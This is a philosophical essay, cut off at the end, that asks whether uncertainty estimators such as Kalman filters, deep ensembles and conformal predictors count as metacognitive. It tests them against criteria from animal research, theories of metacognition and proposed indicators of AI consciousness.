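# Do Kalman Filters, Deep Ensembles and Conformal Predictors Count as Metacognitive?

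## The question and the four criteria

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A person who senses that they are about to remember a name, and so keeps trying, is doing both. Psychologists developed the concept for people and later looked for it in animals, and some researchers now ask whether machines can have it.

One candidate is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson rated its confidence in its answers and used the rating to decide whether to buzz in. In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming called this "very similar to human self-knowledge" and suggested that some computers may have a form of metacognition.

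According to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014), Watson tried to buzz whenever its confidence in its top answer passed an adjustable threshold, by default 50%. A right answer adds the clue's value, v, to a player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so a player who is right with probability p expects to gain pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v, which is positive only when p is above one half. The designers treated 50% only as a prudent default. Watson was slightly overconfident around that level, while later simulations favoured a lower threshold early in the game, partly because not buzzing left the clue to Watson's opponents. Near the end of the game, Watson did not buzz, however high its confidence, if a wrong answer would lose Watson a lead that nobody could overtake.

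So Watson rated its own answer with a number, and that number changed what it did. Few people would call it self-aware for that. The same puzzle arises for engineering tools called uncertainty estimators, which measure how wrong an answer may be, whether they produce the answer themselves or are given it.

Four methods of estimating uncertainty make good test cases. A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. With each estimate it keeps an error covariance, a running figure for the expected squared error. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and the spread of their answers to one input can serve as a measure of doubt. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it many times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its units switched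 off. A conformal predictor uses another model's predictions to return a set of answers instead of one. It uses that model's errors on held-out examples to make the set large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The uncertainty can be epistemic, which more data could remove, or aleatoric, which comes from noise in the outcome itself. Before the first toss of a bent coin, nobody knows how strongly it favours heads. This uncertainty is epistemic, because a thousand tosses would more or less settle the question. If the answer turns out to be 60%, the next toss is still uncertain, and more tosses won't change that, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty looks like a fact about the estimator and aleatoric uncertainty like a fact about the coin, so it matters for metacognition which of them an estimator's number measures.

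### Two levels and one trial

The definition of metacognition as monitoring plus control goes back to work on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into an object level, where remembering happens, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level. Control is the flow down, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object level.

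They also described a "spylike" mechanism outside the scheme, which has information about a system but no control over it. An error covariance that nothing uses seems to be much the same.

The definition does not require monitoring to be accurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, and then recalled 49% of the items. Their monitoring was poor, but it was still monitoring, and it determined when they stopped studying. Poor calibration alone therefore does not disqualify a machine.

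Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, apply the same two parts to machines, defining metacognitive capabilities as the ability to assess the reliability of one's own decisions and to regulate them. Watson would seem to meet that definition. Nelson and Narens suggest that human *Jeopardy!* contestants may buzz on a very quick feeling of knowing, before they have the answer. Watson produced its answers first and then rated them, so it resembles a human contestant less closely than it appears to.

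Animals cannot say how sure they are, so researchers give them an opt-out task. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a task in which the subject may skip a response and take a smaller but guaranteed reward. Suppose a monkey must press one key for a dense pattern of dots and another for a sparse one. A correct press earns three pellets, a wrong press earns none, and a third key always earns two.

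On one trial the pattern lies close to the boundary, and the monkey's visual system classifies it as dense, which is the object-level process. If something in the monkey also registers that this classification has only a 55% chance of being right, that is monitoring. Answering would bring 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 pellets on average, so the third key is the better choice, and pressing it is control. On an easy trial, with a 95% chance of being right, answering would bring 2.85 pellets on average, so the monkey should answer.

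Over many trials, a metacognitive subject should decline mostly the hard items and do better on the trials it accepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metacognition reports that three-year-old children do better on the trials they accept. When experimenters later made them answer everything, they scored higher on the trials they had accepted than on those they had declined. Fleming describes the pioneering animal case, a dolphin named Natua who earned fish by pressing one lever for high tones and another for low ones. He learned to press a third lever, which brought an easier trial, only when the tone was difficult, and he was more likely to press it the longer he wavered between the other two.

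But Natua might have learned only a fact about tones, that the third lever is a good choice for those in the middle. The encyclopedia entry cites computer simulations in which simple reward learning explains the response profiles from such experiments as well as a metacognitive strategy does. A programmer could also pass the monkey's task with one line of code that presses the third key whenever confidence falls below two thirds.

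### Four criteria

A single opt-out task is therefore weak evidence of metacognition, and theorists and experimenters have asked for more. Their requirements amount to four criteria, each of which can be stated as a test.

- Behavioural control: the uncertainty signal must change what the system does. Hold the answer fixed and raise or lower the signal. The system passes if its action changes.
- Flexibility: the same signal must serve several uses and change its use with the goal. Give the system a new goal or a new scale of rewards. It passes if the old signal now guides a different decision, without an engineer rewriting the rule.
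- Transfer: the signal must work on new stimuli or tasks without retraining. Present items of a kind the system has never met. It passes if the signal still shows more doubt over its wrong answers than over its right ones.
- Metarepresentation: the system must have a representation of one of its own representations, for instance of its accuracy. It passes if some internal state stands for how good its estimate is. A first-order representation, which is about the world, is not enough.

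Watson easily meets the criterion of behavioural control, since a rise in confidence from 40% to 60% would normally make it buzz. It is less clear whether Watson meets the flexibility criterion. Its confidence threshold for buzzing could change, and the endgame rule could override confidence altogether, but people wrote the rules for both in advance.

Transfer is the criterion that most directly tests the simpler explanation of Natua's behavior, which is that Natua had only learned to press the third lever for middling tones. That rule is no help when pictures replace the tones, but a subject that responds to its own uncertainty can still use that uncertainty as a cue. Shea and colleagues cite transfer tests and single-neuron recordings in monkeys, rats and pigeons as evidence that internal cues can drive opting out.

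Metarepresentation is the hardest criterion to apply, because behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. The answer also depends on what makes one state *about* another. Shea and colleagues point out that states often carry information about other states. The variance in the firing of a group of visual neurons, for example, correlates with how reliable the resulting percept is, whether or not the brain uses the correlation. On their account, the variance comes to represent reliability once the brain uses it for control. Other theorists require an explicit judgement about one's own uncertainty, which is a much stricter requirement.

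### What a simple system can show

The triviality objection is the charge that a criterion for metacognition or self-awareness is too weak because very simple systems meet it. Its most explicit version concerns consciousness. *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* (2015) presents it as a short argument with premises, and the argument carries over to the Kalman filter with little change:

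1. By some criterion, any system that does X is metacognitive.
2. A Kalman filter does X.
3. A Kalman filter is not metacognitive.
4. So the criterion is wrong.

The 2015 paper gives a real example from the neighbouring debate about consciousness. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to a quantity called phi, and the mathematician Scott Aaronson showed that a large but simple grid of logic gates can have arbitrarily high phi. Tononi accepted that such simple systems are conscious. In the study of metacognition, the usual example is balance. Critics argue that if unconscious predictive control is enough for metacognition, then staying upright is metacognitive too, which they find absurd.

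Someone faced with the Kalman filter can accept that it meets the criterion and ask for a stricter one, but an engineer may then build another simple system that meets that one too. Or they can deny that the filter meets the criterion, for example by arguing that its covariance is not a representation of its own estimate. The paper considers this reply for a camera with an added unit that logs the camera's states, where the defender says that the log entries are not thoughts. But then the argument is about what a thought is, and the original criterion no longer settles the question.

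A third response, Tononi's, is to reject premise 3 and say that people have underrated the filter. This is hard to accept for consciousness, because many people would feel bound to give a conscious machine some moral status. It is much easier to accept for metacognition. As the paper observes, people may be quite open to saying that a simple robot has attention, learning or memory, and metacognition could join that list. Tomasik (2014) raises the further question of whether overly simple self-reflection should carry moral weight, as a problem for views on which only the emotions that someone reflects upon matter.

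The last response is to separate metacognition from self-awareness. The filter may then be metacognitive in a thin sense, and the intuitive objection applies only to calling it self-aware. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) leans this way, noting that modern neural networks produce confidence estimates "without any plausible higher-order phenomenology", that is, with no sign that they experience their own states. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) goes further and defines the two as different kinds of information. Metacognition is information about a system that several of its parts can each report, and consciousness is information that no part carries alone. The separation follows from these definitions, so they are weak evidence for it.

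The clinical support is also shaky. The same preprint cites blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing, as a case of lost visual consciousness with metacognition partly intact. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) interprets blindsight in nearly the opposite way, as competence at a task without metacognitive awareness.

### Indicators of consciousness in AI

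Whether these systems count as metacognitive matters partly because lists of possible signs of consciousness in AI now include metacognition. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), including Fleming, drew fourteen "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. Most of the group published a further article on such indicators in 2026. Two of the fourteen mention metacognitive monitoring. HOT-2 is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". HOT-3 requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong disposition to update those beliefs in line with the results of metacognitive monitoring. Both come from higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way monitors or represents that state.

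Butlin and colleagues think that standard machine learning methods are enough to implement plausible versions of most of the theory behind these indicators. For HOT-2, they describe a second network that takes the activity of one layer of the first network as input and outputs the probability that the first network's representation is accurate. In one training scheme, the second network predicts upcoming representations and lowers that probability when its predictions are wrong. Engineers do something similar when they design tracking filters to discard a radar return that is too far from the predicted position.

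According to the list, a system with more of the indicators is only a better candidate for consciousness, and no combination is endorsed as sufficient. The list also states that deciding whether a system has a given property usually takes some interpretation. Advocates of the underlying theory hold that no current AI meets all of the theory's conditions.

Researchers have nonetheless begun to score language models against these two items. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested HOT-3 by giving two models thirty labelled examples, then asking them to label how strongly an answer dominated their own internal activity. On factual questions, the models chose the correct label from three options 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a pronoun puzzle, one of them barely beat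 chance. Yalon and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of monitoring and say that meeting the criterion would not prove consciousness.

The LessWrong post *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* counts confidence calibration among the abilities relevant to HOT-2. If calibrated confidence is evidence in a language model, it is hard to see why the spread of a deep ensemble, which engineers build to provide calibrated confidence, should not be evidence too. HOT-3 is harder for simple estimators to meet, since none of the four has anything like a general system of beliefs.

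## The view that a reliability signal used for control is enough

Psychologists often define metacognition as "cognition about cognition". Read loosely, this covers any cognitive process that receives information from another and influences it, so all control of thought would be metacognitive. Shea and colleagues, a group of philosophers and psychologists, wanted a narrower definition that still did not require language or consciousness. They count a control process as metacognitive if it uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process. Reliability matters most for uncertainty estimators, but other properties qualify, such as how long a process took or whether it has activated two incompatible responses.

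The main example is a group of visual neurons responding to a line. Their average firing rate represents the line's length, and the variance in their firing shows how closely their responses agree, which indicates how reliable the percept is. On this view, the variance counts as a metacognitive representation if it controls how much influence the percept has on the rest of cognition.

Suppose someone looks at a line while running a finger along it. Vision gives a length of 10 cm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 12 cm with a variance of 4. The best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so vision gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 10.4 cm. Then the light fades and the variance of the visual signal rises to 16. Its precision drops to 0.0625 and its weight to 20%, which moves the combined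 estimate to 11.6 cm. Vision still gives 10 cm and touch still gives 12 cm, so the estimate moved only because the variance changed. This is a simple example of what the behavioural control criterion describes.

The definition does exclude some control. A woman who ignores her phone because she has decided to finish a chapter is controlling her attention, but a goal guides that control. If she rereads a page because she didn't take it in, a property of her own processing guides her, so the control is metacognitive. Shea and colleagues similarly say that representations of value or of abstract goals can guide control without metacognition, whereas a representation that two inconsistent actions are both active is metacognitive.

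### Cheap metacognition and the kind people can report

The same paper uses a distinction from the psychology of reasoning to explain who has metacognition. System 1 processes are fast, run in parallel and put little load on working memory. System 2 processes are slow and serial, depend on working memory, and typically involve conscious representations.

Much control happens without system 2. People slow down after errors they don't know they have made. Some of this unconscious control uses metacognitive information, so metacognition may not be confined to system 2. Shea and colleagues cite a neurological patient who adapted her behaviour to the difficulty of a task although she had no conscious experience of mental effort.

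System 1 metacognition is therefore widespread in their view, and they admit that it is so undemanding that simple reinforcement learning could produce it. Critics of the animal experiments take that possibility as a reason to deny that the animals have metacognition at all. Shea and colleagues see no conflict, because a learning process inside one head can pick up any helpful cue, including the variance of a neural signal. A brain that learns to rely less on noisy signals is using information about its own reliability, however simply it learned to do so.

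If a reliability signal used for control is enough for metacognition, we still need to explain why people also have a conscious, reportable kind. The proposed answer is that this kind, system 2 metacognition, serves control across several people. My learning processes have access to the variance in my neurons but not in yours. If two hunters see a rabbit in different places, each needs to know how clearly the other saw it, and they can only find out by telling each other. System 2 selects metacognitive information to share, puts it in a form that people can report, and works out how to respond to it. It also infers confidence from indirect cues, such as how slowly an answer came.

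Experiments on joint decisions give the idea some support. According to a review by Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, pairs of people who conferred about a faint visual difference did better than either person alone when both were similarly good at seeing it. When their abilities were very different, conferring made them worse. A later experiment reduced the harm by having partners mark their confidence on a visual scale instead of putting it into words, which is awkward for a theory that gives verbal report the central role. Shea and colleagues call the evidence for their hypothesis limited.

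They do propose a test that could count against them. An animal that bets more on its surer choices might have a fixed link from a high-confidence signal to betting. Experimenters would reverse the rewards, so that betting is rewarded after choices that are probably wrong but not after choices that are probably right. An animal with system 2 metacognition should be able to learn the new rule, and the hypothesis predicts that no animal will. This test is close to the flexibility criterion. On the permissive view, however, an animal that fails still has system 1 metacognition, and so would a machine whose uncertainty signal has only one use.

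The two systems may be less separate than they sound. The philosopher Joëlle Proust, replying to readers of The Brains Blog's *Metacognition* (2016), accepts that there are two forms of metacognition but rejects the idea that one handles low stakes until the other takes over. She suspects that even deliberate reasoning relies on system 1 to evaluate its results. If so, system 1 metacognition is still at work when a philosopher judges an argument.

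### Order of behaviour and level of representation

Behaviour is a poor guide to which representations a system uses. Fleming and colleagues deal with this by separating two questions that the word "metacognition" combines.

One question is whether a behaviour is first-order or second-order. A behaviour is second-order if it depends on another of the subject's own behaviours, past or future. For example, saying whether a light flashed is first-order, and saying how sure you are of that answer is second-order. The other question is what level of representation produces the behaviour. The confidence judgement might draw on a representation of the decision itself, a metarepresentation, or only on the evidence about the light. If the same quantity of evidence picks the answer and sets the confidence, nothing in the subject needs to represent the decision.

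The review applies this to animals. Taking the opt-out key is by itself a first-order behaviour, because the animal is choosing one of three responses to a stimulus rather than responding to its own behaviour. A better measure is how long an animal will wait for its reward after choosing. Waiting time is second-order, and experimenters can compare it on each trial with whether the choice was correct. But even a second-order behaviour may need only first-order representations. One model in the review produces both choice and confidence from the strength of the evidence alone.

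Some evidence suggests that people do more than that. Brain damage can make someone's confidence less accurate while leaving their performance on the task intact, which would be odd if a single quantity determined both. The review concludes that at least some separate representation is probably needed, but adds that it need not be a metarepresentation. It treats the question as empirical, with an answer that may differ from case to case. Access consciousness, roughly the availability of a state for report and reasoning, is a third dimension that may vary independently of the other two.

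On the permissive view of Shea and colleagues, a system must represent reliability and use that representation, but second-order behaviour and consciousness are not required. A person's weighting of sight against touch can therefore qualify before they have done anything, and they may not notice it. An image classifier fits the one-quantity model if its top score both selects the label and serves as its confidence. It can produce impeccable confidence reports, but it has no separate signal for the quality of its answer, and whether the score represents reliability depends on what uses it.

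### Fly-swatting and jump-roping

The condition may be too broad. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan raises this worry in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*. If representing one's own mental states without concepts is sufficient for metacognition, then metacognition occurs wherever one cognitive process has the function of monitoring, controlling or calibrating another. Even the most basic mechanisms of movement do that. When someone swings at a fly, the brain unconsciously predicts the course of the movement, compares the prediction with sensory feedback and makes corrections. Swatting a fly and jumping rope would therefore both be metacognitive, and presumably so would staying upright.

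Langland-Hassan thinks this would lose sight of the original goal of understanding an organism's awareness and knowledge of its own mind. He hedges in a footnote, calling the question far more delicate than he can deal with there. His target also differs slightly from the view of Shea and colleagues, since he discusses representations of a mental state's content, while they require only a representation of some property of a process, such as its reliability.

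Jennifer Nagel's *The Meanings of Metacognition* (2014), another commentary on the same book, comes closer to contradicting this view directly. Her example of a process that resembles metacognition "without counting as metacognitive in anyone's books" is the weighting of the senses by their precision. Shea and colleagues had used nearly the same example to illustrate metacognition a few months earlier.

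Nagel argues that weighting the senses by their reliability is not metacognition. Work on how neural populations encode probabilities suggests that the brain does this without a monitor that reads the variance of each sense and assigns the weights. As the visual signal gets noisier, a wider spread of neurons fires, and the spread itself dilutes the effect of vision on the combined result, without any part of the brain evaluating vision. In genuine metacognition, Nagel says, information about one subsystem becomes an input to another.

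Her example of genuine metacognition is fluency, the feeling that a mental task is going easily. In an experiment she describes, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding that many had been hard. The effect vanished when the experimenters told people that background music was interfering with their recall. So the feeling of difficulty influenced the judgement separately from the memories, and people could discount it if they had a reason to. Nothing comparable happens when the brain weights sight against touch.

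### How much the permissive view has to concede

Part of the objection fails because most of what happens in a swat is not metacognitive even on the permissive definition. Predictions of where the arm and the fly will be are about the arm and the fly. Shea and colleagues make much the same point about people who move in time with each other, which they can do using information about the position and path of their limbs.

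But this answer doesn't cover everything. In poor light the brain has to settle how much weight to give vision and how much to give the felt position of the arm. If it does so by their variances, that counts as metacognition on this view. So does learning from a miss. Shea and colleagues hold that a prediction error can represent the reliability of another representation when it causes the system to revise that representation. Shea has defended this claim separately for errors in predicting reward. A defender of the view has to accept that fly-swatting involves some metacognition.

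The defender can then say that metacognition in the lean sense does not imply self-awareness. System 1 representations need not be conscious, and Shea and colleagues decline to speculate about how consciousness emerged. They aim to explain how brains control their own processing and why people share their confidence, a different project from Langland-Hassan's. Nagel herself allows that how broadly researchers use a technical term like "metacognition" is somewhat arbitrary. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, complains that defining metacognition as requiring second-order thought turns a theory into a matter of definition.

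This reply is fair, but stipulating what a word means doesn't explain anything, and the permissive view still needs a reason to class the weighting of the senses with a person's feeling of doubt. The best reason in the paper is that the feeling draws on the weighting. System 2 takes signals that system 1 already has and makes them reportable. Langland-Hassan's own proposal is similar. He suggests that an animal's sense that a trial is difficult may be entirely about the task, but that it is a component of full self-knowledge, because a creature with the concept of uncertainty can follow the rule that if a question is very difficult, it should believe that it doesn't know the answer.

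A Kalman filter contributes to no such self-knowledge, so if that is why the lean capacities matter, the filter has a weaker claim than a monkey does. But the definition doesn't require a contribution to self-knowledge, since Shea and colleagues grant metacognition to animals that may have no system 2. Under the definition as worded, the main obstacle for the filter is the word "cognitive". The error covariance helps to set how much weight each new measurement gets, by arithmetic much like that of the line example, so anyone who wants to exclude the filter must explain why judging the length of a line is a cognitive process and tracking an aircraft is not. A deep ensemble that simply averages its members' answers doesn't meet the definition, because averaging discards their disagreement. It would qualify if a downstream rule, a part that acts on the uncertainty signal, used the disagreement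 to decide whether to answer.

By Nagel's stricter requirement, the filter surprisingly looks more metacognitive than the brain. The requirement excludes the neurons because their variance has its effect without a separate process that evaluates vision. The filter calculates its error covariance as a distinct quantity and then uses it as an input to the next estimate.

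## The views that require more than a reliability signal

Nagel asks for more than a separate signal that feeds into another process. In the same commentary, Nagel argues that a feeling such as fluency guides thinking only when a person takes it to be about one of their own mental states, for instance as a sign that they are remembering a fact rather than guessing. Nothing in a Kalman filter takes the error covariance to be about anything. Other critics of the permissive view also want something more, but they disagree about what. Some require a concept of mental states, and others require a conscious feeling. A third proposal requires a system to represent the process that produces its answers, and a fourth considers the signal's role in later self-knowledge.

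### Concepts of one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Josef Perner hold that metacognition requires using concepts of mental states to think about one's own mind. On their view, a monkey that has lost track of some food is metacognitive only if it can also think something like "I don't know where the food is". Carruthers and Williams (2019) make the related point that metacognition controls other cognition in a way that involves representing it.

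The argument for such a demanding condition is that intelligent behaviour usually doesn't require representing one's own knowledge. In *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, Perner and Dienes give the example of predicting who will come to a meeting. To predict whether you will come, I have to know whether you know about it, but to predict whether I will come, I only have to know about it, not know that I know. So a correct prediction about myself is poor evidence that I have represented my own knowledge.

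They apply this to an experiment by Call and Carpenter, in which chimpanzees and children aged two and a half had to find a reward inside one of several tubes. The subjects peeked into the tubes more often when they had not seen which one held the reward. Ignorance alone could make an animal search, just as knowledge makes it choose, so the peeking doesn't show that the subjects knew they didn't know. It is hard to see what an additional thought about their ignorance would contribute.

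Carruthers offers an alternative account of the feelings involved, which he calls basic questioning. A hungry bee can be curious about where the nectar is without having the concept of knowledge. The content of its curiosity is a question about nectar, and this curiosity moves the bee to look for the answer. Uncertainty in monkeys would work the same way. Proust accepts much of this but argues that such states do involve some monitoring. She asks how a curious animal detects a gap in its information, and by what standard it judges the size of the gap.

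If metacognition requires concepts, none of the four estimators is metacognitive. Someone with the concept of a mistake can apply it to a friend's belief as easily as to their own. A Kalman filter with an error covariance of 4 square metres, or a typical error of about 2 metres, has nothing it could apply to another tracker's estimate.

The drawback is that this requirement also excludes infants and most animals. Children can attribute beliefs to themselves and others only from about the age of five, but much younger children behave as if they had some measure of their own accuracy. In a study by Goupil and Kouider that Proust describes, infants of 12 and 18 months watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes. A curtain then hid the boxes for a while, and when it opened each infant pointed to a box. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the experimenters could time how long the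 infant kept searching. If search time depended only on a fading memory, it should vary only with the delay, but it depended on a combination of the delay and whether the infant had pointed correctly.

That result is suggestive, but memories can differ in strength even after the same delay. A stronger memory could produce both the correct choice and the longer search, so one quantity might still explain both. The evidence from older children is harder to explain this way. Paulus and colleagues taught children aged three and a half to pair animals with objects, tested them, and asked them to rate their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. The children's ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they hadn't. But they looked longer at the high-confidence faces after a correct answer, so their gaze carried information about accuracy that their ratings did not.

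Another study found that three-year-olds' skill at declining difficult trials did not correlate with their scores on false-belief tests. Lyons and Ghetti had reported that opting out and verbal confidence develop in parallel, which favours the conceptual view. However, they first trained the children to connect feelings of uncertainty with words, so the parallel may partly reflect the training.

None of this refutes Carruthers and Perner, who can say that these children show only first-order abilities. But if metacognition requires concepts of mental states, researchers need another word for what infants and rats do, and they will still have to ask whether a deep ensemble does the same thing. Shea takes a position in between, holding that feelings of confidence require no concepts but are more than first-order, because they are about the cognitive process they attach to and affect its results.

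Nagel defends the link to concepts with evidence about how people learn what fluency means. People tend to judge a trivia statement more likely to be true if it appears in high-contrast colours, which are easier to read. In an experiment by Christian Unkelbach, participants learned from feedback that the high-contrast statements were false, and they began to treat ease as a sign of falsity. They did the same with black-and-white statements that felt easy only because they had glimpsed them earlier. Nagel concludes that a feeling guides us through acquired beliefs about how it relates to remembering or perceiving. But participants didn't report noticing that colour contrast affected their judgements, so a learned association between ease and falsity may be enough to explain the result.

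### Feelings about how thinking is going

For Proust, metacognition requires a feeling rather than a concept. She distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which depends on beliefs about oneself and one's abilities, from procedural metacognition, in which a creature evaluates and controls its cognition without concepts of mental states. The creature evaluates its cognitive actions, which are actions whose goal is information, such as trying to remember a name.

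Proust's Brains Blog post *How does metacognition work?* starts with a woman who feels that she knows a name but can't yet retrieve it. The feeling can't come from inspecting the name, since she hasn't found it. Proust thinks there is a simpler explanation than her reasoning about her own mind. When she tries to remember, her brain can use features of the attempt, such as how quickly activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it becomes, to predict whether the search will succeed. It can do this because those features have predicted success or failure in the past. She experiences the prediction as a feeling of knowing.

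The feeling therefore represents no mental content. It concerns what the psychologist Asher Koriat calls the vehicle, the processing that carries a thought, rather than what the thought is about. One piece of evidence is that people can have a strong feeling of knowing when the fragments they have recalled are wrong. Introspecting on the correct answer couldn't produce that feeling, but an active search that seems promising could.

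Learning keeps the feelings roughly accurate. The brain compares its present confidence with a running average of how earlier confidence turned out, and uses the mismatch as an error signal. Proust calls this internal reinforcement, to distinguish it from learning which stimuli lead to food. In rats classifying smells, about a fifth of the neurons recorded in one frontal region predicted whether the choice was correct, and their activity tracked accuracy rather than expected reward.

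Monkeys can also weigh uncertainty against what is at stake. In one experiment, they classified dot patterns as dense or sparse, collecting tokens for correct answers but losing them all after a single error. Before classifying a pattern, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but doing so caused a delay. The monkeys cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. Proust argues that they were not simply avoiding a difficult stimulus, since they still had to classify the pattern afterwards.

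Feelings can work better than a fixed response because they vary in strength and can be pleasant or unpleasant, so they can push an agent a little or a lot towards continuing, stopping or asking for help. Toddlers at 20 months turn to a caregiver for help more often when they can't remember where a toy is, although they do not yet talk about their mental states.

Langland-Hassan objects to the claim that metacognitive feelings represent neural properties. Proust explains these feelings with a computational model in which one mechanism gathers evidence for a choice and a second adjusts how much evidence is needed, based on past successes and failures. Firing patterns are just how brains implement this model, and other hardware could run it too, so the second mechanism can hardly represent firing patterns as such.

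This objection matters for machines, because a signal defined by its computational role can exist in software. Koriat's list of cues includes the number of alternative answers that a question activates. A deep ensemble whose members give five different answers to one input seems to provide much the same cue. Proust's account of where the feelings get their information therefore doesn't exclude the ensemble, so the requirement of a feeling must be what excludes it.

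### Balance, and the level of control

Proust's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the objection about balance to Nagel, although the example in Nagel's commentary is the weighting of the senses. Proust's reply to the objection has two parts.

Part of Proust's view is that control is specific to a level. Balance keeps the body upright, whereas metacognition assesses the quality of information in activities such as remembering or solving a problem. Someone at the edge of a ditch normally asks whether they can jump, not whether they know enough to jump. For Proust, a control process is metacognitive because of its function, whatever the shape of its feedback loop. Replying to a reader of her post who asked about squinting, she compares it with the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light. Both respond to light, but squinting is a way of trying to see better,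 and the reflex protects the eye.

Metacognitive feelings are also conscious. The mechanisms of balance work without the person's involvement, but a person who feels doubt can act on it or ignore it.

The appeal to function excludes balance but not the Kalman filter. A two-legged robot might use a Kalman filter to estimate how far it is leaning and a separate controller to keep it from falling. The controller's purpose is to keep the robot upright, while the filter's is to estimate the lean accurately, which is an informational goal by any ordinary standard. Weighting sight against touch also has an informational goal, and Proust excludes it because it is automatic and happens below the level of the person. So only the requirements of consciousness and the person's control can exclude a process that has an informational goal.

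Proust argues that consciousness plays a role in deciding whether to attempt an answer. The decision involves the chance of success, the reward, the effort and the risk, and conscious feelings could supply a common currency for comparing these different kinds of quantity. But the opt-out task can be solved by multiplying the chance of success by the number of pellets, and nobody thinks multiplication requires conscious feeling. The argument may explain how evolution solved the problem in animals, but it doesn't establish that a system needs consciousness to solve it. In her replies to readers, Proust wrote that she was still trying to solve the difficult issue of why these feelings are sometimes conscious.

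### When consciousness is part of the definition

If metacognition requires conscious feeling, the estimators don't have it, assuming that they feel nothing. But we would then have to know whether a machine was conscious before we could tell whether it had metacognition, so its metacognition could not be independent evidence of its consciousness. The indicators that Butlin and colleagues propose are useful only if researchers can identify metacognitive monitoring without already knowing whether the system is conscious.

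A definition of metacognition that includes consciousness doesn't prevent us from gathering evidence of metacognition. Pain is conscious by definition, and wincing is still evidence of pain. But if wincing were the only sign that a creature was in pain, the wincing would be our evidence that the creature was conscious, and it would be odd to offer the pain as a further reason.

The same holds for Proust's argument that animals have conscious metacognitive feelings. Her reasons are that animals perform like people on tests of perception and memory, that they combine uncertainty with reward, and that similar brain areas are involved. Each of these may be evidence that rats or monkeys are conscious, but calling the animals metacognitive adds no more evidence. Machines lack the similar brain areas, and an engineer can build a machine that imitates the other two features.

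Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, treats it as a problem that some researchers think metacognition and consciousness can occur without each other. If they can't, deciding whether a Kalman filter is metacognitive is as hard as deciding whether it is conscious.

The tests researchers use on animals avoid this difficulty. Proust endorses the psychologist Robert Hampton's list of rules, which does not include consciousness. Some of these rules require a primary behaviour that experimenters can score for accuracy, variation in the subject's accuracy, and a second behaviour that regulates the first and improves its results. A deep ensemble whose downstream rule declines an input when the members disagree meets these conditions, provided it declines mostly inputs it would have got wrong. Hampton's remaining rules exclude responses that depend on cues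 in the environment, on competition between the available responses, or on the subject's own outward behaviour, such as hesitation. Whether the ensemble meets these depends on what makes its members disagree, but none of them requires experience.

### Representing the process behind an answer

In *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) look for a requirement that is stricter than having a confidence signal but that engineers can still meet. They start from higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that consciousness requires metarepresentation, and ask what the term could mean in a neural network.

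Suppose one network turns an image x into a description y, and a second turns y into z. Together the two networks amount to a single transformation from x to z, so z is another first-order representation of the image. If z counted as a metarepresentation because it represents y, which represents x, then every layer of a deep network would be a metarepresentation of the layer before it, and the idea would be useless for explaining consciousness.

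Confidence is the next candidate. Many classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%, and a programmer can take the 67% as the network's confidence. Kanai and colleagues doubt that this number is about the network's own state in the sense that higher-order theories intend. They say that confidence is so simple to compute that it is unclear whether it counts as metarepresentation. Simplicity is a weak reason by itself, because a simple representation can still be a representation. Their stronger point is that the number carries no information about how the network got from the input to its answer.

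They propose that a metarepresentation should represent that process. The idea builds on work by the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues, who gave a second network access to both the inputs and outputs of a first. In the new version, each network is represented as a point in a space where networks that do similar things lie close together, much as language software places words with similar meanings near each other.

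To test this, they used 41 datasets, 20 of them classes of photographs and 21 classes of sounds. They cut the photographs into grey patches of 16 by 16 points and turned the sounds into patches of the same size that show the strength of different frequencies over time. For each dataset they trained 600 small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress their input, here from 256 numbers to 16, and then reconstruct it. The compressing half of each network had 256 × 16 = 4,096 weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

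Then they trained another pair of autoencoders on the weights of the first networks. This pair compressed a network's 4,096 weights to 16 numbers, which were the metarepresentation. They used only 20 of the datasets, half of them visual, to train the pair. To test it, they took networks not used in training and labelled each one according to its ten nearest neighbours in the 16-number space.

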